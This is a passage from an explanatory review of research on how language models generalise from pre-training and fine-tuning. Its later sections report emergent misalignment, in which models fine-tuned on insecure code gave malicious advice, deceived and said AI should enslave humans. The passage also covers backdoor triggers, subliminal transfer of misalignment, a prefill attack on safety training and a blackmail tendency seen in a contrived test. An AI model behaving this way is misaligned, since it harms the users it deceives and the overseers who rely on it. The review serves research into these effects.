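Training on symbols mainly affected how quickly these networks learned from the target data, which they all trained on before the test. None of them could read English or solve a puzzle after training on symbols alone. Compared with no earlier training, training first with the searched programs lowered perplexity by an average of 1.69 after 2,000 steps on the target data, 0.48 after 10,000 and 0.31 after 20,000. In a comparison of three network sizes on encyclopedia text, the benefit at 10,000 steps was smallest for the largest network, which had only 3.36 million parameters.

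The saving is also smaller than it sounds. A new network typically needed about 12,000 steps to match what the searched programs achieved in 10,000. Saving those 2,000 steps took 60,000 steps on symbols, which is worthwhile only if target data is scarce and computing is cheap. The 33% saving that Hu and colleagues report is more impressive because their total includes the bracket tokens.

A lasting difference in what a model can do would be stronger evidence of a general ability than a faster start. The results on logical formulas in the first experiment come closer to showing such a difference. Petty and colleagues saved their models every 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and found that models that had seen more code did not learn faster. Accuracy on the new sentence structures stopped rising early in every case, but it was higher in the models that had seen more code. Those models had trained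 on thousands of formulas, but none with the structure in the test.

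## How rarity, model size and training time decide what is learned

Petty and colleagues could choose how much code each model saw, but not how often any one skill came up in it. In real text, a common skill also tends to be easy and to appear in many forms, so it is hard to say why a model learned it. Some researchers therefore invent tasks, setting how often each one occurs and how difficult it is. They then train many models that differ in one respect and see which tasks each model learns. With very simple tasks, they can also calculate the best possible solution and compare the trained model with it.

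### Competition for room

Larger models learn some things that smaller ones don't. They might just learn faster, in which case a small model would catch up if it had more data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that more data isn't always enough. They start from a formula that fits the loss of many language models:

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀, A and B are constants. The exponents α and β are about 0.46 and 0.51. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α. When a developer splits a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the last two terms are nearly equal. It follows that a model less than about a quarter of that size could never reach the same loss, however long it trained. The formula may not hold at such extremes, as the group acknowledges,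 so this is only a reason to look for the effect.

To find out what the smaller model misses, they studied a linear model that they could solve exactly. It learns a mixture of tasks. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and each feature has a strength, which is how much of the task's answer it accounts for. The model has to compress a long input into N numbers, its width, and all the tasks share these numbers. Dropping a feature raises the average loss by

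usefulness = task frequency × feature strength,

so the best model of width N keeps the N most useful features.

Take an invented case in which a common task has features of strength 1 and 0.5 and a rare task has one feature of strength 1:

| Feature | Usefulness at frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 | Usefulness at frequencies 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, strength 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Common task, strength 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
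| Rare task, strength 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When the common task makes up 90% of the data and the rare task 10%, a model of width 2 learns both features of the common task and nothing about the rare one. When the split is 60% to 40%, it learns the rare task completely but not the weaker feature of the common task. The change happens when the rare task makes up a third of the data. A model of width 3 learns both tasks completely at either split.

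Difficulty has a similar effect. If the task with frequency 0.4 depended on four features of strength 0.25, each would have a usefulness of only 0.1, and a model of width 2 would learn none of them. A model of width 2 could learn the original rare task perfectly if it trained on nothing else. It fails to learn that task from the mixture because the common task's features are more useful and take up the available width.

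Huang's group gave every task its own features, so learning one task could not help with another. The same calculation works for shared features. Suppose the common task has a frequency of 0.9 and the rare task 0.1, and the rare task needs the common task's second feature instead of one of its own. That feature's usefulness is then 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, and a model of width 2 now learns the rare task completely. A task that is rare in the corpus can therefore still be easy to learn if common tasks need the same features.

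The group trained models of many widths on 32 tasks, and their losses closely matched the calculation. Ten times as much training did not help with the tasks a model lacked the capacity to learn. When the tasks also differed in difficulty, models learned some features of a rare task before the weaker features of a more common one, as the formula predicts.

### Gradient interference

The formula gives the best final result, but a model has to reach it one batch of examples at a time. If a batch contains no examples of the rare task, the training step adjusts the shared weights for other tasks and may undo what the model learned from earlier examples of the rare task, an effect called gradient interference.

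The simplest case is one neuron learning two unrelated tasks, one common and one rare. The common task pulls the neuron's weights in one direction, and an example of the rare task turns them slightly towards another. Each later step on the common task multiplies this turn by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01, 100 such steps leave 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of the progress on the rare task, and 300 steps leave 0.2%. With two neurons, each task can have its own. More generally, once a wide model has learned the common tasks well, their gradients become small and interfere little with other tasks.

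Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between rare examples without changing their number. They withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missing examples into one batch. Longer gaps weakened learning at every width, but far more in narrow models. A narrow model improved after each batch but lost nearly all of that improvement before the next, while a wide model retained enough to improve further.

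### Invented tasks in a real corpus

The group then repeated the tests with OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They gave 100 random words secret values from 0 to 99 and added three-word sequences to the text. In the comparison task, the third word shows whether the first has a lower value than the second. For example, "address analyze pony" means that "address" has the lower value, because "pony" stands for "true". In the addition task, the third word is the one whose value matches the last two digits of the sum, so words with values 70 and 45 are followed by the word with value 15.

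Each task had 10,000 possible pairs of words, half of which never appeared in training. A model could get these right only by learning how the words relate. Some tasks appeared about 1,000 times per batch, and others as rarely as once every ten batches. At one example per batch, each training pair appeared about ten times in a full run of 50,000 batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did, even when tested on pairs they had never seen. Rarity therefore affected whether a model learned the skill, but a model that learned it could use it on new cases. This makes the evidence from corpus counts harder to interpret. A model may do badly on rare material because its abilities are limited to cases close to its training data, or because it saw too few examples to learn a general rule. The new cases were fairly similar to the old ones, since they used the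 same 100 words in the same format.

When the comparison task appeared at least ten times per batch, models of all sizes improved in much the same way, but the larger ones improved faster. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, and the larger models did better even with the same amount of computation. The gap between examples also mattered, as the models learned less from 100 examples once every 100 batches than from one example in every batch.

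Measurements of the gradients fit this explanation, though less clearly. The group looked at the neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured whether ordinary text pushed them in the direction the task needed. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.10 for the model with 20 million parameters, with large swings between batches, and almost exactly 0 for the model with 1 billion. A positive average should help the task if anything, so the swings are better evidence of interference than the average. Some of the difference between the models also arises because random directions are closer to perpendicular in a larger network, but having more directions available is part of what the group means by more room.

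These results also suggest that memorising and generalising can work together. A model that forgets each example before the next one arrives can't find what the examples have in common. Huang and colleagues say that memory helps a model learn general rules, at least when the task is rare. They add that giving a model more examples of a task may teach it the task more efficiently than building a larger model.

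### Thresholds

Competition for a model's limited capacity can also make learning start abruptly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web pages mixed with different proportions of invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the data or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share passed 30%. When the share was fixed, model size had a similar threshold.

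Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, the small model had trained on each one about 3,000 times by the end of an extended run and could still recall almost nothing. Whether a model learns a fact therefore depends on the fact's share of the data and the model's size, as well as the number of times the fact appears. This is one reason to be careful about applying a line fitted to one model's corpus counts to another model.

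The researchers explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a bag of limited size. The model uses its capacity wherever that lowers the loss most, which is on the web text until the biographies are common enough. In line with this, the models learned more biographies when the researchers removed some from the training data, because the rest then appeared more often.

The same kind of threshold appeared for calculating the slope of a line, a skill Ruis and colleagues had also studied. So a small trial model may gain nothing from a dataset that would help a large one, which makes small trials a risky way to choose data.

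### Skills built on simpler skills

In the cases so far, other tasks have mostly made the rare one harder to learn. But *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a task that networks could learn only when they also trained on other tasks.

The input is a string of ones and zeros with 4 control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit is linked to its own four task bits. When one control bit is on, the network has to output whether its four task bits contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 linked bits.

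The 16-bit version is very hard to learn directly. A network that has found 15 of the right bits still does no better than guessing, so it gets no sign that it is close. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. But a network that can already tell whether each group of four has an odd or even number of ones can combine those results. If the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, two of the groups are odd, so the total is even.

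When training included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task. None of 40 learned it from the combined task alone, even after 2 billion examples. Networks with two hidden layers learned faster than those with one, which fits the idea that an early layer handles the groups and a later one combines them. The transfer ratio T is undefined for a result like this, because training on the target data alone produced no gain, which makes the denominator zero.

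Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that a self-driving car can learn to drive without reading a large body of text. Real skills seldom divide so neatly into parts, and most allow some partial success. Still, the experiment offers a reason broad training might help with a narrow skill. That explanation would also fit Qwen 2.5 Coder's quick progress in Gleam.

The group also tried to isolate single skills within a network. They trained networks on two separate families of these tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving one family's combined skill. The remaining networks could often partly recover the other family's skill with a little more training, so the two skills had been sharing neurons. The amount of sharing varied between networks. Training with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero separated the skills much better.

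Researchers removed the neurons that seemed to matter least for predicting Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. After some retraining, the model performed no better than when they had removed neurons at random. They therefore found no distinct set of Python neurons, although their method was simple and a better one might find some.

Where a skill sits in a network is distinct from how widely it applies. A skill that works on only one kind of input may be spread over thousands of neurons, while a very general one may depend on a few. Michaud and colleagues note that the two are still related. If a model is a large collection of separate skills, it should be possible to extract a strong specialist model from it. This would be harder if the model relied on a single unified procedure. Their results don't settle which is the case.

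### Switching between checkpoints

In all of these experiments, a model either learns a skill or doesn't. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found something less orderly in larger models. They tested checkpoints of OLMo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion and 70 billion. Each test tempts the model with an easy pattern that leads to the wrong answer:

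| What the prompt contains | Answer from the pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with the labels swapped, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Algebra problems whose answer is always 83, then one with a different answer | 83 | 16 |
| Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Obviously true and false claims, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
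| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | None in particular | The doctor's name |

On the sums with rising answers, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar jumps occurred in all six tests and both model families. In the last test, OLMo3-32B could name Hitler from the facts about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95%. There were only five test questions for each figure, so changes in the answers to a few of them could produce a swing that large.

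When it scored 0%, the model seems to have still been able to subtract but to have continued the sequence instead. Its accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics problems, stayed stable throughout training. Every worked example in the prompt fits both subtraction and continuing a sequence, and a model trained on text prediction has some reason to predict that a list of rising numbers will continue.

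The switches also affected what models learned from fine-tuning. In the unnamed-city task from *Connecting the Dots*, success depended on which checkpoint the researchers fine-tuned. Another test used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same fine-tuning made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

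Larger models generalised more often, and on some tests the smaller ones stayed with the pattern throughout training. But the larger models had no advantage when the group plotted scores against total computation instead of tokens. Huang's group did find an advantage at equal computation, though they measured whether a model could learn a rare task, while these tests measure whether it avoids an easier answer.

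### Is it only noise?

The changes don't look like ordinary measurement noise, because the standard benchmarks didn't jump as well. The scoring probably doesn't explain them either. A tiny shift in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers jumped too.

Another possibility is that each step overshoots a little at a high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around a good setting instead of stopping there. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints should cancel out much of this movement. If a weight is 4.8, 5.3 and 4.9 at three checkpoints, the average of 5.0 is probably closer to the good setting than most of the individual values. *WSM* (2025) describes averaging as a way to smooth out the noise of training. NVIDIA's developers averaged checkpoints throughout the 25-trillion-token training run described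 in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), because the scores of individual checkpoints were noisy while the learning rate was constant.

Wen and colleagues averaged sets of five consecutive checkpoints along the jumping curves. This made the jumps smaller but didn't remove them, so fluctuations in the weights probably explain only part of the effect. They also trained a checkpoint for one more step, and its answers barely changed, even at a large learning rate. This test is limited, because neighbouring checkpoints in the example above are 20 billion tokens apart. That is thousands of steps at a few million tokens each, over which many small changes could add up.

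The best check would be to train the same model again with the data in a different order, but this is very expensive at 32 billion parameters. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* did compare five runs, though it measured the loss on individual tokens, not answers to trick questions. Sudden rises and falls in this loss were surprisingly consistent across the runs, so at least some abrupt changes during training are not random.

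### Choosing data to stop the switching

The most direct evidence that the data matter comes from an experiment on OLMo3-32B. Wen and colleagues used the original run to find training data that had pushed the model towards the right answers on the rising sums, and other data that had pushed it towards the pattern. They then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on one of these sets or on a random sample. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on the random sample, but with either chosen set it settled into the behaviour that set was meant to produce.

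Random drift in the weights would not produce this result, since data chosen for their earlier effect had the same effect again. But the group used the same test to choose the data and to measure the result, so the model may have become better only at ignoring rising sequences. They call the experiment preliminary and don't identify what the useful documents had in common.

A second experiment looked for wider effects by comparing two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that did well on most of the group's tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that did badly (at 4.9 trillion). After the same further training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so some of this gap may be chance. The gap was larger in a test of safety training, where an attacker writes the opening words of a harmful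 reply and the model has to avoid continuing it. The first checkpoint resisted 53% of the time and the second 21%. The first also did better than the final checkpoint from pre-training, so more training doesn't always produce a model that generalises better.

### Explanations for the switching

Wen and colleagues think the cause is limited capacity. In their view, a network first learns circuits (sets of weights that work together) for simple patterns, and circuits for general procedures must then compete with them for capacity. The data in each stretch of training may determine which circuits get it. They base this explanation on the thresholds that Gu's group found. It would explain why larger models generalise more often.

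However, capacity alone should favor the same solution throughout training. The data were shuffled, so each stretch of 20 billion tokens should contain nearly the same mixture, and in Huang's linear model the same mixture always has the same best solution. Capacity could still produce switching if the two solutions were almost equally useful, say 0.30 and 0.31, because small random differences in the data could then change which one was better. That seems plausible for a prompt that fits two rules, but nobody has measured it.

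The group also didn't locate the competing circuits. Wen and colleagues described the two behaviours as distinct algorithms run by distinct circuits in the first version of the study, from May 2026, but worded this more cautiously in the September version. The switches also don't look like changes in a single model-wide setting. Across checkpoints, scores on two collections of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on film reviews and topic labels were almost uncorrelated. The correlations were higher in larger models, and much higher between paraphrases of the same reviews.

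*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains what models learn as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one experiment, small transformers see balls drawn from an urn and predict the next colour. A model can memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls come from, or it can count the colours seen so far, which also works for new urns. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns but is more complex when there are many of them. With a moderate number of urns, the models began by counting and later switched to memorising, so longer training made them worse on new urns and tied their ability more closely to the training urns.

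A formula with three adjustable numbers predicted the models' behaviour almost perfectly throughout training, but it describes a gradual change between strategies, not repeated jumps between them. Simplicity was also a poor predictor of which OLMo3 checkpoints would generalise. Wen's group tried several measures of solution complexity and found average correlations between 0.35 and 0.56, while picking the best layer for a random measure gave 0.4.

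*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt can appear and then vanish even in models with fixed features, which cannot form new circuits. An ability can therefore appear and vanish without competition between circuits, though such competition may still be the cause in a large transformer.

Chance also affects whether and when a model acquires an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that models of the same size can split into those that succeed at a task and those that fail, depending only on the random numbers used to start training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Abilities such as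 continuing a repeated sequence appeared suddenly and at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

The sudden change came when attention heads learned which parts of the text to attend to. Baherwani's group copied the attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the change into the one just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. They also report that abilities did not disappear once learned, which seems to contradict the results from OLMo3. The tests probably explain the difference, because continuing a repeated sequence is itself a simple pattern and nothing in those prompts favored a different response. A model can therefore keep an ability but become less likely to use it.

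### From small models to frontier models

Bigger models learn rarer and more difficult things, and this is the finding most likely to hold at larger scale. It appeared in the linear model, in OLMo models whose sizes differed by a factor of several hundred, and in the trivia results of Kandpal and colleagues. The order of learning also looks similar in realistic training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* tracked features inside language models and found that more complex ones formed later.

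The exact thresholds are unlikely to hold for models thousands of times larger. A model with 70 million parameters needed biographies to make up about 30% of its data. Gu's group found that this threshold falls predictably as models grow, following a power law, but their largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. Tasks probably still compete for capacity in frontier models, because their corpora are also larger and more varied, and so always contain rarer tasks. The jumps in OLMo3-32B and Apertus-70B support this, since those models struggled with harder versions of the tasks that smaller models failed.

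Toy tasks also leave out most of the ways in which real skills overlap. Huang's group made their linear tasks completely separate, and Michaud's group made theirs fit together exactly, but a real skill such as reading a contract shares parts with many others. Predicting what a frontier model will learn would require knowing which parts are shared, not just how often contracts appear in the corpus.

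The switching between checkpoints is even harder to extend to released frontier models. Wen's group tested models in the middle of general pre-training, when the learning rate is usually still high, and scored their immediate answers. Frontier models have been through later stages with selected data and a falling learning rate, and they can usually write out their reasoning first, which gives them a chance to detect an error such as 68 − 60 = 4. Companies don't publish these models' intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can't see whether the same switching occurs during training.

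## What further training shows about skills from pre-training

Researchers can probe a base model with the methods companies use to train models further before release. They train it on a small, narrow set of examples and then test it on something else. If its behaviour changes in areas the examples never touched, the examples can't account for all of the change, so pre-training must already have linked the areas in some way. For example, Qwen 2.5 Coder improved quickly in Gleam after a little further pre-training.

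A narrow change is harder to interpret. If a developer fine-tunes a model on polite answers to cooking questions and it becomes polite only about cooking, it may have no general concept of politeness. But it may also have one that the training didn't require it to use, because a rule that applies only to cooking fits the examples just as well.

### Wrappers around old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a certain letter occurs in a string.

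Suppose a model can count a's, and the researchers fine-tune it to count b's. In some of their fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeds the number of a's by a fixed amount, say 2. The string "abbcabb" has two a's and four b's, so the model can get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 2. On the string "aaab", this method gives 5, although there is only one b.

The fine-tuned models usually kept the old ability and learned a small adjustment to its output, which the group calls a wrapper. A simple classifier could still recover the old answer from a model's internal states. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original data, often returned the model to its original task. The group found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories. The same thing probably happened when ordinary Wikipedia text undid the Circuit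 Breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

This was early evidence that fine-tuning tends to adjust existing abilities instead of creating new ones. It applies best to light fine-tuning, since the group considered only small datasets and learning rates well below those of pre-training. The group also assumed that pre-training on a large corpus nearly always gives a model some ability relevant to the new task. The letter-counting example also shows that test scores can mislead, because a model that merely adds 2 would score perfectly on test strings drawn from the same source as its fine-tuning data.

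### What reinforcement learning needs from pre-training

Reinforcement learning rewards a model only when its own attempts succeed, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

Researchers often test whether further training adds new skills or makes existing ones more reliable by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts already has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 128. If training raises the 5% to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but its pass@128 hardly changes. A large rise in pass@128 means the model now solves problems it almost never solved before.

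*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses this measure in a controlled study of two kinds of generalisation: solving problems that combine more steps, and applying familiar reasoning in a new setting, such as a word problem about a zoo instead of a school.

For reinforcement learning to reliably extend a skill to a new setting, that setting had to appear in pre-training, but a small amount of exposure was enough. On problems with more steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were hard for the model but not out of reach. Adding mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, also helped. With the same total computation, the combination did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

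These results support each hypothesis only in part. The skill carried over to settings that the corpus barely covered, which favours generality, but the model needed a starting point from pre-training. If the same holds for programming, reinforcement learning alone might never teach talkie to write Python, but training it on a small amount of code first could make that possible.

### Single skills and combined tasks

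A model that has every skill a task requires may still be unable to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures (the lists, trees and tables in which programs store information). A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might add two steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

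The group trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on either single operations or sequences of them. Both versions trained for the same number of steps and received a reward only for a correct final answer. Training on single operations made the model better at those but did little for sequences, especially ones that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. Two other models, from the OLMo and Llama families, showed the same pattern, and so did a small trial in which a model had to call one or several software functions.

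The difference was largest for a kind of tree where the model must work out several branches and then merge them. Every version of the model was close to perfect on single steps, but the version trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on the full task as problems got longer.

He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit:

failure rate on sequences ≤ C × error rate on single operations.

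C depends on how much more often a situation arises in sequences than in the single-operation data. If deleting the only item in a list makes up 0.1% of the single operations but happens once in every sequence, C is at least 1,000. A model that always gets this deletion wrong can still score 99.9% on single operations, yet it fails every sequence. A task with branches can also create situations that never occur in the single-operation data, and then the formula gives no guarantee.

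The group also tested models trained on combined tasks with problems that required skills outside that training, such as organising points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a tree. Scores rose only modestly, although the training had carried over to longer problems and to trees of different shapes.

The training method also affected the result. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked solutions instead, it did well on problems of the lengths it had practised but much worse on longer ones, where performance held up better after reinforcement learning. The same starting model can therefore appear to generalise more or less widely depending on how researchers train it.

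### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour learned in fine-tuning can spread much further than these skills did. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to answer requests for code with insecure programs, without telling the user about the flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. This is the emergent misalignment that Wen and colleagues tested for at different checkpoints.

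The fine-tuning does not seem to have simply removed the models' safety training. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and other models that the group fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not become misaligned more broadly.

The effect also occurs in base models, which have had no safety training to lose. How often it occurred depended heavily on how the training text labelled the speakers:

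| Speakers in the training text | Misaligned after secure code (%) | Misaligned after insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User and Assistant | 2.6 | 58.2 |
| User 1 and User 2 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

The same insecure programs had about ten times the effect when the text presented their writer as an assistant. The models apparently learned more about the assistant's character than about how to write programs or how people in general behave.

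Rates of misaligned answers vary widely between models and tests. One Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave such answers only 4–5% of the time. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. Some of the highest rates come from questions the researchers picked by hand, or prompts that asked for answers formatted like Python code. Prompts that resemble the training data produce more misalignment, so the behaviour depends partly on the form of the prompt, even though it spreads across subjects.

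*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes attempts to produce emergent misalignment more reliably and with a smaller change to the model. Full fine-tuning made a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters give misaligned answers up to 36% of the time after one pass through the data. Gemma-3-12B needed three passes to reach 10%. The researchers then froze the Qwen model's weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to one layer that can push the model's internal state in a single direction by varying amounts. The model still gave misaligned answers between 9.5% and 21.5% of the time.

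This is the best evidence in the section for shared structure. One direction in one layer is too small to store separate lessons on how to give bad advice about medicine, money and marriage. The model must already have been able to produce all of these, and pre-training must have connected them closely enough for one change to trigger them all. OpenAI found an internal pattern of activity that fits this description. It became stronger when a model behaved badly. Directly strengthening it made the model less aligned, and weakening it made the model more aligned. The model had learned the pattern from text that describes bad behaviour.

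Good behaviour also seems to spread from one topic to another. *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment* reports preliminary experiments in which training on well-behaved answers about bioethics also improved answers about environmental policy.

It is less clear which part of the corpus creates the connection. Web text includes many stories and predictions about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of discussion about AI, and found that it contributed to misalignment. Levine and colleagues ask more generally how much of what researchers know about language models is true of human language and culture, and how much only of the web.

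Talkie is a useful test case because its pre-1931 corpus includes plenty of writing about swindlers and poisoners but should contain almost nothing about AI assistants. Insecure Python code would mean little to it, so the harmful examples would have to suit the period, such as dangerous remedies for a fever. If training on these examples made talkie deceitful about unrelated subjects, modern writing about rogue AI could not be the main cause.

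### Behaviour tied to incidental features

Developers usually assemble the data for further training from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show that models also learn accidental features of these sets. They mainly studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose further training data are public:

| What the prompt contains | What the training data contained | What the model does |
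|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one programming set | Answers a question about language with code |
| LaTeX, a notation for formulas | One mathematics set with LaTeX in 23% of its prompts and a Python algebra library in 65% of its answers | Invents the output of a tool it cannot use |
| Headings such as "Context:" | Data-extraction tasks with very short answers | Answers without showing any reasoning |
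| "When did [a person] invent [a thing]?" | About 250 questions that credit the wrong person | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |

These habits can lower test scores. When the group added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used the algebra library 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The habit persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 1,500 logic questions, rewriting the prompts in the style of the extraction tasks made Tülu 3's answers 70% shorter and lowered its accuracy by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed. The layout of a question evidently affected whether Tülu 3 used reasoning it was capable of.

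Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of the invention questions to test whether the data caused the false denials. The models denied fewer true facts when the training data included fewer questions with false premises, or more correctly answered questions about real inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. These results are strong evidence that the data caused the false denials at the fine-tuning stage, although the group did not repeat the full reinforcement learning that usually follows.

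The group also built an automatic search for such failures and ran it on several commercial models of late 2025. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the right answer. Of the 75 prompts the search returned for this type of failure, 52% made Haiku wrongly contradict the user, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Ordinary users would see far lower rates, because the search keeps the prompts that cause failures most often. But the failures did not depend on exact wording, since reworded prompts still produced them in tens of percent of attempts across most of the experiments.

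### How both can happen

Fine-tuning examples show what a model should do but rarely when it shouldn't do it, so many rules fit the same examples. Other training data can exclude some of these rules. In the main emergent misalignment experiments, the model trains only on insecure code, so no example contradicts a broad rule such as "the assistant does harm". By contrast, only 250 of the about 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data deny an invention. A model that denied everything would be wrong on nearly all the others, so training favours a rule that applies only to a certain kind of question.

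The effect of the speakers' names fits this explanation, since the misalignment covered many subjects but depended on who was speaking. Betley and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment can depend on a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that switches it on. A behaviour can therefore cover almost every subject and still depend on a narrow cue. A milder case is Tülu 3, which learned from only 220 training prompts that Ai2 had made it, and then sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

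This explanation accounts for known results better than it predicts new ones. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* suggests that a general theory of when narrow training has broad effects may be hard to find, although some methods can predict emergent misalignment from a dataset without fine-tuning a model on it.

Some broad changes may not come from links between ideas. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits of Google's Gemini models, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out fine-tuning examples that displayed a trait was surprisingly ineffective at removing it from the model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers eliminated these two traits, but dropping the prompts altogether did not.

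One possible cause of a broad change after further training is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's answers even though the answers are unrelated to it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) studies it alongside emergent misalignment, since misalignment can pass to a student through data that looks harmless. The effect occurs when the two models started from the same weights. A broad change of this kind therefore reflects the models' common origin and is poor evidence that pre-training connected the subjects involved.

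### Character and ability

Even where pre-training did create the connection, a change in character is weak evidence of general ability. A base model can already continue the speech of a doctor, a liar or a villain, because its training data contains all of them. Engels and Nanda discuss the persona selection model, the theory that further training mainly determines which of these characters the assistant will be. If this theory is right, emergent misalignment requires the model to have a broad idea of a villain, but each villainous answer could still resemble text it has seen.

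Tests of misalignment and mathematical ability are also scored differently. Thousands of different replies to a question about marriage would count as malicious, while a hard equation may have only one solution. Pushing a model in one direction can therefore make many of its replies malicious, but is unlikely to make it solve an equation it had no means of solving. Researchers also usually discard incoherent replies before calculating the rate of misalignment, so a model can score highly on this measure while getting worse at answering questions.

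The same caution applies to the opposite result. Haiku 4.5 gave the right sum while telling the user that the sum was wrong, so its mistake is very weak evidence about whether its arithmetic is local. Chunky behaviour shows that a narrow cue can control when a model uses an ability, though the ability may be much broader.

A new skill is stronger evidence because the model needs a procedure that works. A Gleam program has to run, and a rise in pass@128 requires correct answers to problems that the model almost never solved before. However, further training alone may have taught the skill, as it may have when talkie and its web twin learned to repair software.

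## Uneven abilities and new results in frontier models

The most capable models, called frontier models, have been through all these kinds of training, and their abilities are very uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Several researchers and writers trace this unevenness to the training data, though they disagree about how far a model can go beyond that data.

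### Rare tasks and difficult tasks

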